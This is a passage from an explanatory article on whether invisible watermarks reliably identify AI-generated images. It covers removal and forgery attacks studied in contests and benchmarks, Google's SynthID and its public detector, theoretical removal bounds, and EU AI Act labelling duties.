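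A watermark that fails against skilled attackers can still be useful, because most people who share an AI image have no reason to remove its label, though someone passing off a fake photograph as evidence does. Casual users can also use tools that skilled people have built. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* describes UnMarker, which its developers say can remove any AI image watermark without knowing its design. If such tools become easy to run, a casual attempt may be nearly as dangerous as a skilled one.

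### What a missing or detected mark shows

The table gives the chance that an image is AI-generated, assuming that half of the images a journalist checks are AI-generated, the detector wrongly flags one unwatermarked image in 1,000, and nobody forges watermarks. The 99.98% survival rate is Google's figure for its own watermark after everyday edits. The 4% rate is roughly the share of watermarks still detectable after the contest winners' attacks.

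| AI images that carry a mark | Marks that survive | Chance of AI origin if the detector finds no mark | Chance of AI origin if it finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.98% | 0.02% | 99.9% |
| Half | 99.98% | 33% | 99.8% |
| All | 4% | 49% | 98% |
| Half | 4% | 50% | 95% |

A missing mark is strong evidence that an image is not AI-generated only in the first row, where every image generator adds a mark and nobody attacks it. If half of AI images never had a mark, a third of the images without one are AI-generated. After a skilled attack, the journalist can learn almost nothing from a missing mark.

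A detected mark remains good evidence that an image is AI-generated in every row, because the detector rarely flags a clean image. The evidence is weaker where AI images are uncommon. If only one image in 100 were AI-generated, the 99.9% in the first row would fall to 91%.

Forgery would undermine a detected mark much more seriously. Cao and colleagues describe attackers who copy a valid watermark from a legitimate image onto harmful content, giving it a false origin. The contest scored only removal, not forgery. But the kind of encoder that the fifth-place team used to overwrite StegaStamp messages could presumably also write an owner's message into an ordinary photograph.

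Google's detector looks for content created or edited with AI, so even a genuine mark may mean only that someone used AI to retouch a real photograph.

### From the contest to Google's SynthID

The contest's StegaStamp and Tree-Ring watermarks came from academic research. The attackers had a public copy of StegaStamp and repeated feedback from the leaderboard, whereas a company can keep its watermarking program private and limit access to its detector.

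The largest known deployment is Google's SynthID. Google says it has marked more than 180 billion items (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that, like StegaStamp, adds its mark to finished images. Google chose this design so that one detector could cover all its present and future image generators.

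The paper tests SynthID-O, a version of SynthID for outside partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday edits. The table compares its true positive rate (TPR) at a 0.1% false positive rate (FPR) with those of StegaStamp and Meta's WAM watermark.

| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All 30 kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% | about 72% |
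| All 30 kinds, greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% | about 67% |
| Changes of position or shape only, greatest strength | 99.97% | 76.04% | about 16% |
| Several edits combined, greatest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% | about 27% |

Human raters also found that SynthID-O left the fewest visible flaws of the watermarks compared, and StegaStamp the most. The team that built SynthID chose the edits, so an independent test might give lower scores. Still, the results are strong evidence that a watermark can survive ordinary editing without spoiling the picture.

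The evidence about deliberate removal is much more limited. Gowal and colleagues say they made SynthID resistant to weak, ready-made regeneration tools, but they report no detection rates under attack. They say perfect security is impossible and aim instead to make large-scale attacks too expensive for anyone without inside access. *MarkNull* (2026) reports that SynthID failed against stronger attacks, but the test used only 20 images.

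In April 2026 a developer claimed to have found a way to weaken or copy SynthID's mark. Google denied that the tool could systematically remove the mark, according to AI Directory. To prevent copying, Google trains the mark to depend on the image that carries it, so a pattern copied from one image should not work on another. Gowal and colleagues also suggest checking a marked image against a database of images that Google generated.

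The contest's clearest warning for SynthID is about attackers obtaining marked and unmarked versions of the same image. Gowal and colleagues say such pairs make attacks significantly easier, especially against marks added to finished images, and the winners' attack on StegaStamp relied on them. Google can keep its own pairs private, but a partner that uses SynthID as a service also has access to both versions. Each new partner therefore makes the label more useful but also gives attackers another possible source of such pairs.

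Google can update the detector when it learns of a new attack, but it cannot change the marks in images already in circulation. A weakness in the mark itself could therefore affect old images long after Google has fixed it for new ones.

### What a public detector gives users and attackers

On October 7, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a standalone website for checking images and other media, which had been open only to selected testers for more than a year. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the site reads SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow.

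Before that, people could check for Google's marks in its Gemini app and for OpenAI's on OpenAI's website, but neither service could read the other's marks. With the new site, users don't have to guess which company made an image. Google's checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome already handle more than a million requests a day, according to *Google's AI content detector now available to the public* (Kitson, 2026).

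The site cannot recognize AI images in general. Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess (2025) made this point in *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*, when the detector worked mainly on Google's own output. The partners have widened its coverage, but it still misses images from generators that don't use SynthID.

An attacker can also use a public detector to check whether a removal attempt has worked. The detector gives a result for each image, whereas the contest leaderboard scored only whole sets. Whitwam warned in May 2026, in *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*, that making scans too readily available could help people get around SynthID.

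Google's site requires a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Simons objects that this excludes some people who want to verify an image, but accounts also make it easier to limit repeated queries. Gowal and colleagues list such limits as a possible defence. The limits slow an attacker down, though someone with one important image to disguise may need only a few tries.

### Are invisible marks removable in principle?

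Xuandong Zhao, Lei Li, Yu-Xiang Wang and their colleagues argued mathematically at NeurIPS 2024 that invisible watermarks can be removed. An invisible watermark must change the image only slightly, so regeneration can remove it if the attacker adds enough noise.

Let Δ be the distance between the marked image and its unmarked version, measured over all the numbers that represent the image. Suppose an attacker adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to each number. The detector must now distinguish two overlapping bell curves whose centres are Δ apart. If it wrongly flags a share α of unmarked images that have had the same treatment, then

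TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + Δ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, even the best possible detector catches at most 1.8% of marked images when σ equals Δ, and at most 14% when σ is half of Δ. When σ is a fifth of Δ, the limit is 97%, which hardly constrains the detector. The limit still applies after a generative model removes the noise, because the model sees only the noisy image and cannot recover information about the mark that the noise destroyed.

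The proof guarantees removal, but the picture's quality afterwards depends on how much noise the attack needs. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. If a watermark changes each by one brightness step out of 255, the total distance Δ is √786,432, or about 887 steps. Noise of that size would obscure the picture as well as the watermark. Attackers do better by adding noise to the image's latent instead of its pixels. They can also use less noise than the proof requires and rely on real detectors being worse than the best possible one. StegaStamp survived in WAVES, which shows that a strong watermark can withstand the noise in a typical regeneration attack.

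Mehrdad Saberi, Soheil Feizi and their colleagues proved a related limit for diffusion-based regeneration. If a watermark makes only subtle changes to an image, any detector used after regeneration must either miss many marked images or wrongly flag many clean ones. They found regeneration ineffective against watermarks that make larger changes and used a different attack on those.

A watermark can avoid the detection limits in these proofs by changing the picture's content. Tree-Ring, for example, alters the layout, so the marked picture has no nearly identical unmarked version. Δ is then large, and the formula permits almost perfect detection. Zhao and colleagues proposed such content-based marks as an alternative. These marks can still be insecure, however. The contest winners removed Tree-Ring with a small sideways shift, which does not rely on noise to hide the signal.

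### Newer watermarks in WARP

*WARP* tested 32 watermarks, 26 added to finished images and six added during generation. None withstood all 34 attacks. Many of the newer methods withstood moderate compression, blur and small crops, but many otherwise robust marks failed when the image was rotated by anything other than a right angle. Methods with a separate mechanism for realigning the image withstood rotation better.

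Longer messages made watermarks more robust, up to a point. *WARP* sets its thresholds by assuming that each bit read from an unmarked image is a fair coin toss. At its false positive rate of 0.01%, a 32-bit message needs 27 matching bits, or 84%, while a 100-bit message needs only 69%. The longer message can therefore lose a larger share of its bits and still be detected. But ChunkySeal's 1,024-bit message was no more robust than some much shorter ones, probably because fitting in so many bits invisibly weakens each one.

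The coin-toss assumption is a weakness of the benchmark. Gowal and colleagues say that real bits usually do not behave like coin tosses, so they measured false positives on large sets of images instead. The actual false positive rates in *WARP* may differ from 0.01%, and by different amounts for different watermarks.

*WARP* recommends built-in marks when a company controls the generator, because only they reliably survived regeneration. MaXsive, which, like Gaussian Shading, places the mark in the starting noise, did especially well. But the advice should not extend to every built-in mark, since regeneration almost erased Stable Signature in WAVES.

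The benchmark also tested adding a second watermark over the first. Most marks survived a second mark of a different type, but adding the same type again usually erased the original. Marks made with a secret key could survive a second mark of the same type if it used a different key. Built-in marks were almost unaffected by marks added later. A secret key should also make forgery harder, although *WARP* did not test that directly.

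### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. A successful removal attack would therefore not by itself put a provider in breach, but a provider could hardly justify a mark that ordinary compression destroys.

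Article 50(4) separately requires people and organizations that use AI to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text to the public. An invisible watermark cannot meet this requirement because viewers need a label they can see.

The EU AI Act's transparency duties begin to apply on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith reports that a later package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, extended the deadline for machine-readable marking to December 2, 2026, but left the disclosure deadline in August.

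The Commission's code of practice is voluntary, but Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board have judged it adequate for demonstrating compliance, which gives companies a strong reason to sign. Google signed in July. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, cited SynthID and C2PA, an industry standard for signed metadata, as parts of the company's approach. Article 50 does not prescribe a particular technique or require more than one layer of marking.

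### One layer among several, or false confidence

Metadata is information stored with an image file, such as which program made the image and when. C2PA adds a cryptographic signature, so that software can check who supplied the information and whether anyone has altered it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes combining C2PA with the SynthID watermark. Metadata carries more detail, but a screenshot, an upload or a change of file format can remove it. The watermark is more likely to survive these changes.

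Combining metadata with a watermark clearly helps with ordinary editing. It helps much less against a skilled attacker, who can easily remove the metadata and then has only the watermark to defeat. A database of generated images could add another layer, because searching it for similar pictures requires no hidden signal in the image. Gowal and colleagues caution that such searches cost more and produce more false matches as the database grows.

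Watermarks can still help identify misleading images, because many of these spread through people who never try to remove anything. The University of Waterloo team presents its removal tool as evidence that watermarks offer no defence against deepfakes, which goes too far if it means that watermarks are useless. But people who set out to deceive can attack the mark or use a generator that never adds one. Critics worry that labels will make people trust images that lack them, and they are right about deliberate deception, since a trusted labelling system might make a deceiver's unmarked images more convincing.

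Labelling also increasingly relies on invisible watermarks. Bonk (2026) reports in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that in August 2026 Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from AI content while keeping the invisible one, SynthID. Viewers will learn that those images are AI-generated only if they, or the platform they use, check for the invisible watermark.

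Careful wording of a detector's results can reduce the risk of false confidence. When OpenAI's tool finds neither metadata nor a watermark, it gives no definite conclusion about whether OpenAI's products made the image. A platform would not be justified in labelling such an image "not AI" just because it lacks these marks.
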